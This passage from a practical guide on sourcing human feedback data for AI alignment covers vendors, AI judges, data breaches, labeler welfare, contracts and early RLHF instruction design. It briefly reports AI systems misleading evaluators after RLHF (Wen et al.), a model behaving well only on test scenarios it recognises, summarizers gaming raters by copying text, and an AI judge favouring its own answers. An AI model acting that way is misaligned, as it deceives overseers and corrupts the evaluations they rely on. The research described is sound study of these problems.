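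Ought, a research organization, spent about 15 hours a week gathering data, more than a third of a full-time job, and would gladly have handed the work over. L Rudolf L and Putz turned the job down because they doubted that enough other customers would want the service.

### Is the trouble with people or with providers?

L Rudolf L and Putz concluded that human data is painful mostly because people are messy to work with, and partly because providers do a bad job. Staff at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had used Surge for a safety experiment, told them the same. People are slower than code, and they misunderstand things.

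Researchers often work out what they want by looking at data that turned out wrong, and then they change the instructions. No provider can work this out for them. The graduates faced an extreme case when they considered a bounty of up to $1.2 million from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, for 100 interactive stories of about 300,000 words each, annotated with the storyteller's thoughts. They declined partly because the plans for using the stories seemed vague, and researchers had repeatedly told them that a good dataset needs a clear purpose.

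But several of the complaints concern things a provider can change. OpenAI's staff blamed organizational barriers and poor communication more than any lack of technical knowledge at Surge. Redwood found Surge slow to return new batches at first but "pretty good" toward the end. Perez's and Bowman's groups noticed a benefit from changing suppliers, which suggests that the choice of supplier matters.

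For WebGPT, OpenAI outsourced recruitment and did the rest of the work itself. The 60 percent figure therefore reflects how much time managing human data takes a team that does most of it in-house. WebGPT doesn't settle whether to use a provider, because it doesn't show how much time a full service would have saved.

So the graduates' evidence doesn't support the word "mostly" in their conclusion. It seems safer to say that researchers will still have to decide what counts as a good answer and notice when that definition is wrong, whoever they hire, while a competent provider can take over recruiting, payment, scheduling and most of the software. A provider will therefore help a lot if the team spends most of its time chasing freelancers, but little if that time goes to the definition.

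### Spare suppliers and superficial alignment

L Rudolf L and Putz also considered whether a new company would be useful even if Surge was good. Surge might change direction or lose its leaders, and alignment teams would then want a second supplier. They guessed that the best provider had perhaps a 10 percent chance of disappearing, and thought the next best would probably not be much worse. A rival might also push existing firms to improve and keep their margins low. But one more startup in a crowded market would put little pressure on them, and if it won every alignment customer, Surge might stop trying to please those customers.

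Later events support the case for having a backup provider. When Scale's largest customers left after Meta invested in it, they had plenty of other firms to turn to. A small team can keep its own copies of the instructions and test items so that it can move them to another provider, which is cheaper than founding a company.

A more fundamental objection is that better feedback may not help with alignment in the long run. It makes today's models more useful, which attracts investment and may speed up AI development. It might also produce models that only look aligned and give people a false sense of security. L Rudolf L and Putz took this objection seriously but thought the benefits outweighed the risks, reasoning that whatever improves the alignment of current models is worth exploring further.

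Barnes replied that replacing workers who believe a common misconception with better-educated ones fixes that misconception, but she didn't think this improvement would scale to more capable models. Reliable workers still matter because many proposals for supervising advanced AI require people to follow complicated procedures, such as using a tool that looks for a model's mistakes. Researchers can't test these proposals if the workers don't read the instructions.

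An experiment two years later showed how feedback from conscientious people can go wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had a model answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They hired 35 people on Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, gave them three minutes per answer and paid them double when they judged it correctly. After RLHF, these evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the model was barely more accurate. In one version of the experiment, they accepted 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent. On a programming task, the share of wrong programs that student evaluators accepted also rose after RLHF, by about 18 percentage points.

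The models were small, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current systems. Still, the model became better at persuading these evaluators even though they had relevant experience and a financial reason to be right. Hiring more people like them for the same three-minute task would probably have changed little, but more time or better tools for checking the passage might have helped. That fits Barnes's view that better supervision methods need good workers but can't be replaced by them.

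### In-house teams and expert networks

By 2022 the large labs were already bringing some of this work in-house. According to L Rudolf L and Putz, Anthropic was hiring a human-data team, DeepMind could use Google's crowdworker service, and OpenAI had at least one specialist and was advertising for more. 80,000 Hours profiles Long Ouyang, a member of OpenAI's safety team and first author of the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and volunteered when the team remarked that a cognitive psychologist would be useful for collecting human data.

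Few people have all the necessary skills. 80,000 Hours wanted experience with surveys and experiments, data analysis, some machine learning, some web development and an aptitude for operations. L Rudolf L and Putz expected a typical project to need at least three people to cover these skills. A large lab can keep three such people busy all year, but a group of five researchers would spend a large part of its payroll on them.

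Labs with their own annotators still buy data from outside providers. Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure*, which draws on an interview with Prolific's chief operating officer, describes internal annotators as useful for ongoing, repetitive work. It says labs go to outside providers for a second opinion on a model's behavior, or for kinds of people they don't have on staff. Prolific has a commercial interest in saying that labs need providers, but this division of labor is plausible, since a staff of 30 annotators, for example, can't stand in for speakers of 40 languages.

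Expert networks are the other big change. Mercor didn't exist when L Rudolf L and Putz did their interviews. One researcher told them that getting feedback on code quality was infeasible because software engineers' time cost too much. Several firms now sell that kind of work, though engineers are still expensive.

The graduates identified data from highly skilled people as the most likely gap in the market, and companies responding to commercial demand have since filled much of it. They also considered starting a company that would serve any AI developer, but rejected the idea because they thought it would be harder to build and more likely to speed up AI capabilities. They were right that the industry would grow quickly. They may have been too pessimistic about how much room it had for newcomers, but nothing since suggests that alignment teams alone could have supported a large company.

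### Labels from an AI model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed how much of the labeling a model could take over. The goal was an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Anthropic's earlier assistant often evaded such requests because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to them. Correcting this with human labelers would have required new instructions and a new round of labels.

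Instead the team wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary English. A model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer in light of a principle and rewrote it. The team trained the assistant on the rewritten answers. A model then chose which of two answers better fit a principle, and the team used these choices in place of the workers' judgments of harmlessness to train the reward model.

The project still relied on workers to judge helpfulness, supply many of the harmful prompts, and compare the finished assistants. They preferred the new assistant to those trained on human labels for harmlessness. The team could also redefine harmlessness just by editing a principle and running the model again.

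The following year, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarizing texts and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Developers have since used the same kind of AI judge to evaluate models and to score answers against rubrics, as Lambert describes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show in more detail where these judges can be trusted.

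AI judges are good at spotting carefully defined behavior. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable AI conduct, six people judged whether 90 items were violations, with two people on each item. The pairs agreed 88.9 percent of the time, and the AI judge agreed with people about as often. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that writes and scores tests of a chosen behavior. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking), and the runner-up reached 0.75. Serious disagreements came from very technical transcripts and borderline behavior. The team had refined the judges' instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so a judge with untested instructions may well do worse.

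A team that checks an AI judge only by its overall agreement with experts can miss both bad judgments and an easy fix. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what chatbots do when a user disagrees with them. As part of the labeling, experts and an AI judge sorted what became of the chatbot's original claim into four categories. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two experts reached 0.54 with each other, and the judge reached nearly the same level, 0.52, with an expert. Yet on the responses where both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9 percent of the time. Using just two categories, for whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, raised that figure to 85.2 percent.

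For fact-checking, a mixture of AI and human labels did best. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI model with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time. Workers from Prolific were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI model was least confident, the workers' majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the model 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also showing these workers the search results and quotations the AI model had found raised it to 91.3 percent.

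Humans thus handled about 15 percent of the sentences. The gain was modest and depended on the AI model judging its own uncertainty fairly well. The Prolific workers had no special skill in checking facts, and the answers counted as correct came from more careful human raters. Jain and colleagues show that an AI model can beat ordinary paid workers at this task, but not that it can beat the best people a team could find.

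AI judges do worse when the question is what experts or users prefer. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare answers from four AI systems, then gave three AI models the same comparisons. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the physicians'. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.47. Combining the judges into a panel didn't help; its correlation was about −0.07.

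With only four systems to rank, a single swap changes these correlations a lot. Two physicians judging the same pair agreed about three quarters of the time, so they weren't a perfect standard either. OpenEvidence both ran the survey and made the winning system, but this conflict of interest matters more for its win than for the comparison between human and AI judges. *DSArena* (2026), which has people and AI judges compare the work of data-science agents, found a similar mismatch without that conflict. AI judges favored analyses that used more tools and produced more files, while people cared relatively more about speed and clear visuals. Replacing the people with AI judges changed the overall ranking of the agents.

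Agreement among several AI judges can still help sort easy items from hard ones. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three AI judges compared pairs of edited texts. When all three agreed, their choice matched the human consensus 77.4 percent of the time, against 57.9 percent when they split. The split cases are good ones to send to people. But even the unanimous choices differed from the human consensus more than a fifth of the time, so a team shouldn't treat unanimity as proof that a label is correct.

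A team can test an AI judge against its own workers before relying on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one human labeler at a time and checking whether the AI model or that person better matches the remaining labelers. The comparison can favor the AI model slightly because it costs less. The model counts as an acceptable replacement if it wins the comparison with at least half of the labelers. The method assumes that the same people labeled shared items, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to datasets in which different people labeled different items.

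### A decision procedure

1. Decide whether the experiment is about people. If it measures what persuades, misleads or pleases them, the team needs human participants. A panel such as Prolific is usually the simplest source, unless they must have special training.

2. Have two researchers label about 50 items separately. If they often disagree, they should rewrite the definition before paying anyone, because every other option depends on it.

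3. Try a current AI model on the same items, preferably one from a different developer than the model under study. Look closely at the items on which both researchers agreed. If the AI model does well there, use it for most of the work and send people the cases where it is unsure, plus a random sample of the rest.

4. If people must do the labeling, choose them by the shape of the job. A few freelancers suit a small task whose instructions keep changing. A managed service suits a large task with settled instructions, and an expert network suits one that needs professional knowledge. Hire staff if the same kind of work will continue for a year or more.

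5. Run a small paid pilot and log the researchers' hours in two columns, one for defining the task and judging the results, the other for recruiting, software and administration. If the second column is the longer one, hand more of the work to a provider.

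## Terms to settle before work starts

A pilot shows whether the workers can do the task, but not what will happen to the project if hackers break into the provider, another AI company buys half of it, or it shuts down. The pilot also may not reveal how the provider treats its workers, especially if the buyer never speaks to them.

Large labs can put these terms in a contract. A small team usually gets the provider's standard terms, and on Upwork or Prolific it has to accept the platform's rules. The team still decides what to upload, which copies to keep and how to design the task, and careful choices can make up for several missing clauses.

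### Keeping the project confidential

The Mercor breach of March 2026 began with LiteLLM, a free third-party program that developers use to connect their applications to AI models. The hacking group TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's release system ran automatically, and this apparently gave the group the credentials to publish software under LiteLLM's name. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on March 24. They searched any computer that installed them for passwords and access keys and sent these to the attackers.

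The attack endangered systems that fetched the newest version during those minutes, but not those set to keep using a specific older version. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack reached about 2,500 organizations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), but it cautioned that the figure needed independent verification. Mercor confirmed to Nolan that it was among the victims (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). It said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work.

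What the thieves took is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, which seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The stolen data may have included the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. These details come from the hackers and court filings, so they could be exaggerated.

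Mercor's customers also worried that the thieves might have learned how they select, label and use training data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

LiteLLM, the same entry point, was compromised again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM had accidentally published a master key in May and removed the file, but forgot to cancel the key. An attacker used the key to distribute another malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. A provider that promises to fix its security after one incident may still depend on other people's software.

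In 2025 Scale and Surge exposed project documents through open links. Business Insider reported in June that Scale kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the files included contractors' names and comments on their work. Scale then turned off public sharing and began an investigation. In July, Inc. magazine described a publicly accessible Surge document of chatbot safety guidelines, and Business Insider found a Surge spreadsheet of the websites that workers on an Anthropic project could and couldn't use. The practice was probably so common because open links are convenient when thousands of contractors need the same page.

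Leaks like these can ruin a test. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a certain kind of question, and 20 questions from a 100-question test leak with their answers. If the leaked questions end up in the model's training data, it may get all 20 right, along with 60 percent of the other 80. Its score would then rise from 60 to 68 percent, although it's no better at the task.

Tests of a model's behavior are even easier to spoil. An experiment on whether an AI agent will break a rule to finish its job works only if the agent treats the situation as real. A model that has trained on a description of the scenario may recognize it and behave well only there. The researchers would see an improvement and could not easily tell that it was false.

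The borderline examples are the sensitive part of safety guidelines. An example that pairs a request the model should refuse with a similar one it should answer shows an attacker how to rephrase the first so that the model answers it. The general principles are less sensitive, since some developers publish theirs. In a study of human judges, leaked instructions might reveal to participants which wrong answers the researchers planted.

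The easiest way to protect a test is to limit how much of it outsiders see. People who write test questions don't need to see the whole test, so a team can divide the writing among separate groups, have its own staff write the last fifth and assemble everything on its own computers. If a model later does much better on the outsourced questions than on equally hard ones that never left the team, the outsourced ones have probably leaked. A team can also put a unique random string in every file so that developers can filter the file out of training data and the team can search for stray copies.

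A clause requiring the provider to delete files after delivery would have left less to steal through the poisoned software, which a confidentiality clause would not have stopped.

### When a rival buys the provider

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's rivals had been sending Scale their instructions and prompts, which show where a developer thinks its models are weak. Scale said it would remain independent and keep protecting customers' data.

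That didn't reassure its largest customers. Google moved to cut ties with Scale, where Reuters reported it had planned to spend about $200 million that year, and Microsoft and xAI left too. OpenAI also ended its contract, though it said it had begun winding down the work before the deal. It was enough for the customers that a competitor now owned half the firm and employed its former head, even without proof that Meta had looked at anything.

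Scale has new leadership, has turned toward corporate customers and has recently cut jobs, so a buyer who liked its work in 2024 should run a new pilot before ordering again.

For an outside alignment team, conflicts of interest are a bigger danger than exposed trade secrets. Suppose a nonprofit hires workers through Scale to test whether Meta's models give dangerous advice. Scale's staff may do the job honestly, but Meta owns nearly half of the company, which gives readers a reason to doubt the results. Dependence on customers can create the same problem. Mercor gets about nine tenths of its revenue from makers of foundation models, so it could lose business if its workers embarrass a major customer.

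The team can ask who owns the provider and which labs are its largest customers. It can also remove the names of models from the material, so neither the workers nor their managers know whose product they're judging. The team should ask for a contract that requires notice of any change in ownership and lets the team leave without a penalty and take its files. A small team with one supplier needs that right to leave more than a lab with several, but is less likely to get it.

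### When the platform closes

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk in July 2026. In late August it announced that the site would close on September 30, giving existing customers 35 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Insurance and travel companies that still used the service had to find another quickly. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) adds that Amazon named no official replacement and gave no specific reason for the closure.

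When Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, buyers had until October 30 to check work that was waiting for approval. After that, Amazon approved it automatically and the buyer paid for it. According to Amazon's closure notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), transaction histories will remain available only until January 28, 2027. The closure also affected buyers who had never used the site directly, because two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, had offered Mechanical Turk's workers for labeling and review, and that option ended on the same day.

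A researcher with a half-finished study can't simply complete it on another platform. Suppose 200 people on Mechanical Turk judged answers without an AI assistant, and the researcher then recruits 200 people on Prolific to judge answers with one. If the second group does better, the assistant may have helped, or Prolific's participants may be more careful. The researcher has to run both conditions again on the new platform. Pooling the old and new data works only if each condition has the same mix of participants from the two platforms.

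Repeating old studies is also harder now, because researchers built many datasets and experiments on Mechanical Turk and nobody can return to the same pool of workers. If a repeated study gives a different result, the cause could be the new workers, the passage of time or a mistake in the original. The later Mechanical Turk studies may also be a poor standard of human judgment, since a 2023 study found that up to 46 percent of the site's workers were using AI models for their tasks.

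When a labeling project changes platforms, the researcher can partly remedy the problem by giving the new workers a few hundred of the original items before collecting anything new. If they match the old labels about as often as the old workers matched one another, the change probably matters little for that task. This comparison requires the individual labels, because an average or a majority vote doesn't show how much the original workers disagreed. It also requires the exact instructions, the interface, the screening test, the pay and the dates. A team should save all of these on its own computers at the end of each project, and shouldn't keep a large prepaid balance with any provider.

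### OpenAI's toxic-text project in Kenya

Workers' terms are the easiest for a buyer to ignore, because a project can deliver usable data while treating workers badly. A safety project at OpenAI is the best-documented example.

GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a filter that would catch such text before users saw it and help remove it from future training data. Training the filter required labeled examples, so starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" firm. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers in three teams labeled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

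OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo calculated that the workers received between $1.32 and $2 of that after tax, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also had to cover its offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. These are legitimate costs, but even Sama's highest figure is less than a third of what OpenAI paid.

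The two sides also disagree about the workload. Three workers said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, which most people can't read in two minutes, so the faster pace would have made the labels less reliable as well as harming the workers.

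All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene involving a child. They said the counseling was unhelpful, and rare because the pressure to be productive left little time for it. Two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It said it had understood that workers could see a counselor alone and decline any task without a penalty.

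Perrigo had payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, so the evidence on pay is strong. The evidence on psychological harm comes from only four of about 36 people, though the harm is easy to believe given what they were reading. OpenAI's reply suggests it relied on Sama's assurances when it could have asked a few workers directly.

The right to decline a task may also have been worth less than it sounds. Junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because of the explicit content. Those who declined that content presumably lost the bonus, which was nearly 30 percent of their combined pay.

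The project ended eight months early, after a separate pilot in which Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI in February 2022. A billing document classed some of the images as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it hadn't opened them. Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI. Several workers said their managers had attributed the cancellation instead to a TIME investigation that month into Sama's content moderation for Facebook.

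Ending the work protected the labelers from the text but cut their income. One labeler recalled that when managers told them Sama didn't want to expose them to such content again, they answered that they needed the work to support their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects and the others lost their jobs. A buyer who learns of bad conditions should therefore first try to improve them. If the work has to stop, the contract should require that the workers be paid for a notice period.

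Sama later gave up sensitive content but still lost a contract with Meta, and in April 2026 it prepared to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that by November Sama was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits. When Nabiswa wrote *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, more than 100 former workers were still seeking redress over their working conditions.

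### What workers in the United States report

Low pay is also a problem outside Kenya. In 2025 the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 at length. Most of the concerns in their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, are as much about hours and preparation as about the hourly rate.

The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid makes about $11.75 an hour overall. The workers also complained of unpaid training and of suddenly losing access to work. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

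Several of the findings should worry even a buyer who cares only about data. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. An alignment team may spend a month refining its instructions and then lose the benefit because the provider gives workers only ten minutes to read them.

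A union trying to organize these workers has an interest in publicizing bad conditions, and dissatisfied people may have been more willing to answer. The respondents were employed through chains of contractors that serve big technology companies, so their experience may not generalize to a lawyer who earns $100 an hour through an expert network. Such experts can lose work just as abruptly, though. Katya's project at Mercor, described at the start of this reference, stopped after two days.

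Many people still want this work. Krista Pawloski, who has campaigned for better conditions on Mechanical Turk, began working there in 2008 while on maternity leave. She began doing it full-time in 2012 after losing another job, because it let her care for a son with special needs. She told CNBC that the work provided meaningful income with flexible hours and could be done remotely, even on a phone. Workers like her might be worse off if a buyer responded to criticism by requiring fixed shifts. Paying for waiting and training time addresses more of their complaints.

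Kenyan workers have also organized. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns against low pay. Organizing is difficult when workers don't know who their colleagues or customers are. *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (Brown University, 2026) describes one student's attempt to trace these connections, which so far links 13 labeling companies to 141 customers and 31 countries. A buyer can learn some of this much more easily by asking the provider which countries the workers are in and which subcontractors employ them.

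### Contractors or employees?

Most US providers treat their workers as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or pay for compulsory training. Workers have challenged this in California, where the law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business and that the person runs an independent trade of the same kind. The second condition is hard for a data-labeling company to meet, because labeling data is its usual business.

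Two suits, filed in December 2024 and January 2025, accused Scale of misclassifying and underpaying workers. A third, also filed in January 2025, alleged that labeling violent and abusive material had harmed workers psychologically. Scale replied that it warned workers about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programs. In May 2025 a worker brought a proposed class action against Surge, alleging that it misclassified its workers and did not pay them for training.

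Mercor's contractors had a different grievance after the breach. On April 1, 2026, Lisa Gill filed a proposed class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people, alleging that inadequate security had exposed them to identity theft and fraud. A provider that interviews workers on video and checks their identity documents can assure buyers that the experts are real, but these records are very damaging if they leak. A buyer who demands strict identity checks therefore shares some responsibility for how long the provider keeps the records.

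If workers win employee status, providers will owe more for each hour of work. European rules are also moving toward employee status. An EU directive agreed in 2024 gave member states until December 2026 to adopt rules on platform workers' employment status and on management by algorithm. These rules cover microtask platforms. A team planning a long project should ask who pays any added costs if the law changes partway through. It should also take legal advice before supervising a provider's contractors day to day, because close control can make the buyer a joint employer.

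### Guidance for buyers

DeepMind worked with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and nonprofits, to turn general principles about this labor into something a researcher could follow. In 2022 they published five steps:

1. Choose a suitable way to pay, and pay every worker more than the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the full project.
3. Choose workers who are suited to the task.
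4. Give them instructions or training materials that somebody has tested.
5. Set up clear and regular ways for workers and researchers to communicate.

A pilot can change the price per item. Suppose a team offers $2 per item, and the pilot shows that a typical worker needs 12 minutes. That comes to $10 an hour, so the team raises the price to $3 to reach $15. But a careful worker who takes 18 minutes still earns $10 an hour and will be tempted to hurry. For difficult judgments, it's usually better to pay by the hour.

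Communication would have helped in Kenya too. One of Sama's labelers found a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous and asked OpenAI whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer. Researchers can use questions like this to find gaps in their definitions, and a labeler who gets no reply has to guess.

The guidance is voluntary and easiest to follow when the buyer sets the pay, as on Prolific. With a managed service, the buyer can demand a minimum in the contract but may have no way to confirm that workers receive it. If the provider allows it, a short anonymous survey asking workers what they earn and how long the tasks take is an inexpensive check. A refusal is some reason to doubt that the minimum is being paid.

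Ethics review does not cover all human-data work. The main US rule on research with people, the Common Rule, applies when a study aims to produce generalizable knowledge and collects information about living individuals. A worker who labels a passage as hateful provides information about the passage, so the project usually needs no review. A study of whether a flattering chatbot misleads its users collects information about the users, so it does need review. Workers can also become research subjects if the analysis changes, for example if a team starts to investigate whether older workers label differently from younger ones.

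Universities generally send studies with human participants to a review board, which may exempt low-risk ones from full review. Researchers have to apply before collecting data. Companies and nonprofits without federal funding often fall outside the federal rule requiring review, but they can hire an independent board, and a university collaborator may need approval anyway. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors who use crowdworkers to report the instructions and pay the workers received and, where relevant, any ethics approval.

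Under this definition, a board would probably have had no reason to examine the Sama project, since OpenAI was collecting labels of text. Yet the labelers faced far more risk than most participants in psychology experiments. A team should therefore set its own limits for distressing tasks, even when no board requires them.

### Contract checklist

The time limits below are reasonable opening requests, not industry standards. A team that can get only a few of these terms should put deletion and the pay floor first, because it can't provide either itself.

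| Term to request | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| The provider reports a breach within 72 hours and lists the project files it affected | Months after Mercor's breach, outsiders still had mostly the hackers' claims and court filings to go on |
| The provider deletes project files, and identity records it no longer needs, within 30 days of final delivery | The data reportedly stolen from Mercor included years of interviews and identity documents |
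| Only named accounts can open instructions and test items | Scale and Surge left documents open to anyone with a link |
| The provider gives notice of a change in ownership, and the buyer may leave with its files and without a penalty | Meta bought nearly half of Scale while Scale was working for Meta's rivals |
| The provider gives 90 days' notice before ending a service, refunds unused money and exports every worker's individual labels | Amazon gave Mechanical Turk's customers 35 days |
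| Workers receive a stated minimum per hour, which also covers training and required waiting | Sama's workers took home $1.32 to $2 of a $12.50 rate; most of the surveyed US workers waited unpaid |
| Distressing work has a daily limit and individual counseling in paid time, and workers can switch tasks without losing income | Sama's workers disputed its account of the counseling, and much of their pay depended on explicit content |
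| A named person on each side must approve any new category of sensitive material | Sama and OpenAI blamed each other for the collection of illegal images |
| If the project stops early, workers receive two weeks' pay | Sama's labelers lost a bonus or a job when the OpenAI work ended |
| The provider names its subcontractors and the countries where people do the work | The Brown map had to reconstruct these links from outside |

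## Collecting demonstrations and preference judgments

After signing a contract, a team has to explain to strangers what a good answer looks like. It writes instructions, tries them on a few people, chooses a larger group, trains them and answers their questions while they work. Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic went through these steps in four projects between 2019 and 2022, and each team published an appendix about its workers. A team today could still easily make the mistakes made in those projects, even though the models are long out of date.

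*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used preference judgments to teach OpenAI's GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT, to continue stories and summarize texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to summarization and collected the judgments much more carefully. The InstructGPT team then extended the method to requests of every kind. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic also trained a general assistant but gave their workers far more freedom.

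### Instructions and the summarizers that copied

In the 2019 project, Scale AI's workers read a text and chose the best of four summaries. The written guidance was only a few lines long. Workers were to choose a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and to avoid one that added information. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

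After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time when it summarized Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time when it summarized news articles. Yet workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles.

Workers preferred copied sentences to human writing partly because Ziegler and colleagues had asked them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's news summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they doubted that accuracy alone explained the preference, and suspected that some workers were mainly checking whether sentences were copied, because that is quick to do.

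A team can look for loopholes like this before it pays anyone by writing the laziest answer that satisfies every line of the instructions. Here, that would have been three sentences pasted from the article. If the researchers dislike that answer, the instructions need another line.

Under the 2019 instructions, workers also had to guess how much a small made-up detail mattered. For example, a man might write on Reddit that he has a first date at the beach tomorrow and wants tips, and a summary might say the date is "on Saturday", which isn't in the post. In 2020 the researchers removed this ambiguity in their guide to scoring summaries from 1 to 7.

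| | Instruction, paraphrased | Verdict on "Saturday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before (2019) | A summary is bad if it includes information that isn't in the text | The worker has to guess whether one harmless word makes the summary bad |
| After (2020) | A summary that adds anything at all gets at most 5 for accuracy, and one that adds something substantial gets about 4 | 5 for accuracy |

Workers gave each summary a separate score for coverage, which would be lower if the summary left out the beach. But when they compared two summaries, they had to weigh one fault against another. The researchers gave them six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post, and admitted that there were no fixed rules for trading them off.

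In one hard case, seven workers compared two summaries of a bride's account of dreading shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. The first summary conveyed her general worries but invented a doubt about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four workers chose the first and three chose the second. A more detailed rule could have told them which to choose, but only if the researchers had first decided which fault was worse.

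For its final evaluations, the InstructGPT team wrote a rule that usually put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. An answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless could still win if it was much more helpful and didn't involve a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, workers asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

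Sensible instructions can have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues told workers to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that workers had rewarded hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

### Trying out the task first

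Stiennon and colleagues made many comparisons themselves and hired a few workers to make comparisons too. They discussed the disagreements, then wrote a guide for a larger group. For the scores from 1 to 7, they ran a further trial with a few workers and expanded the guide to answer those workers' questions.

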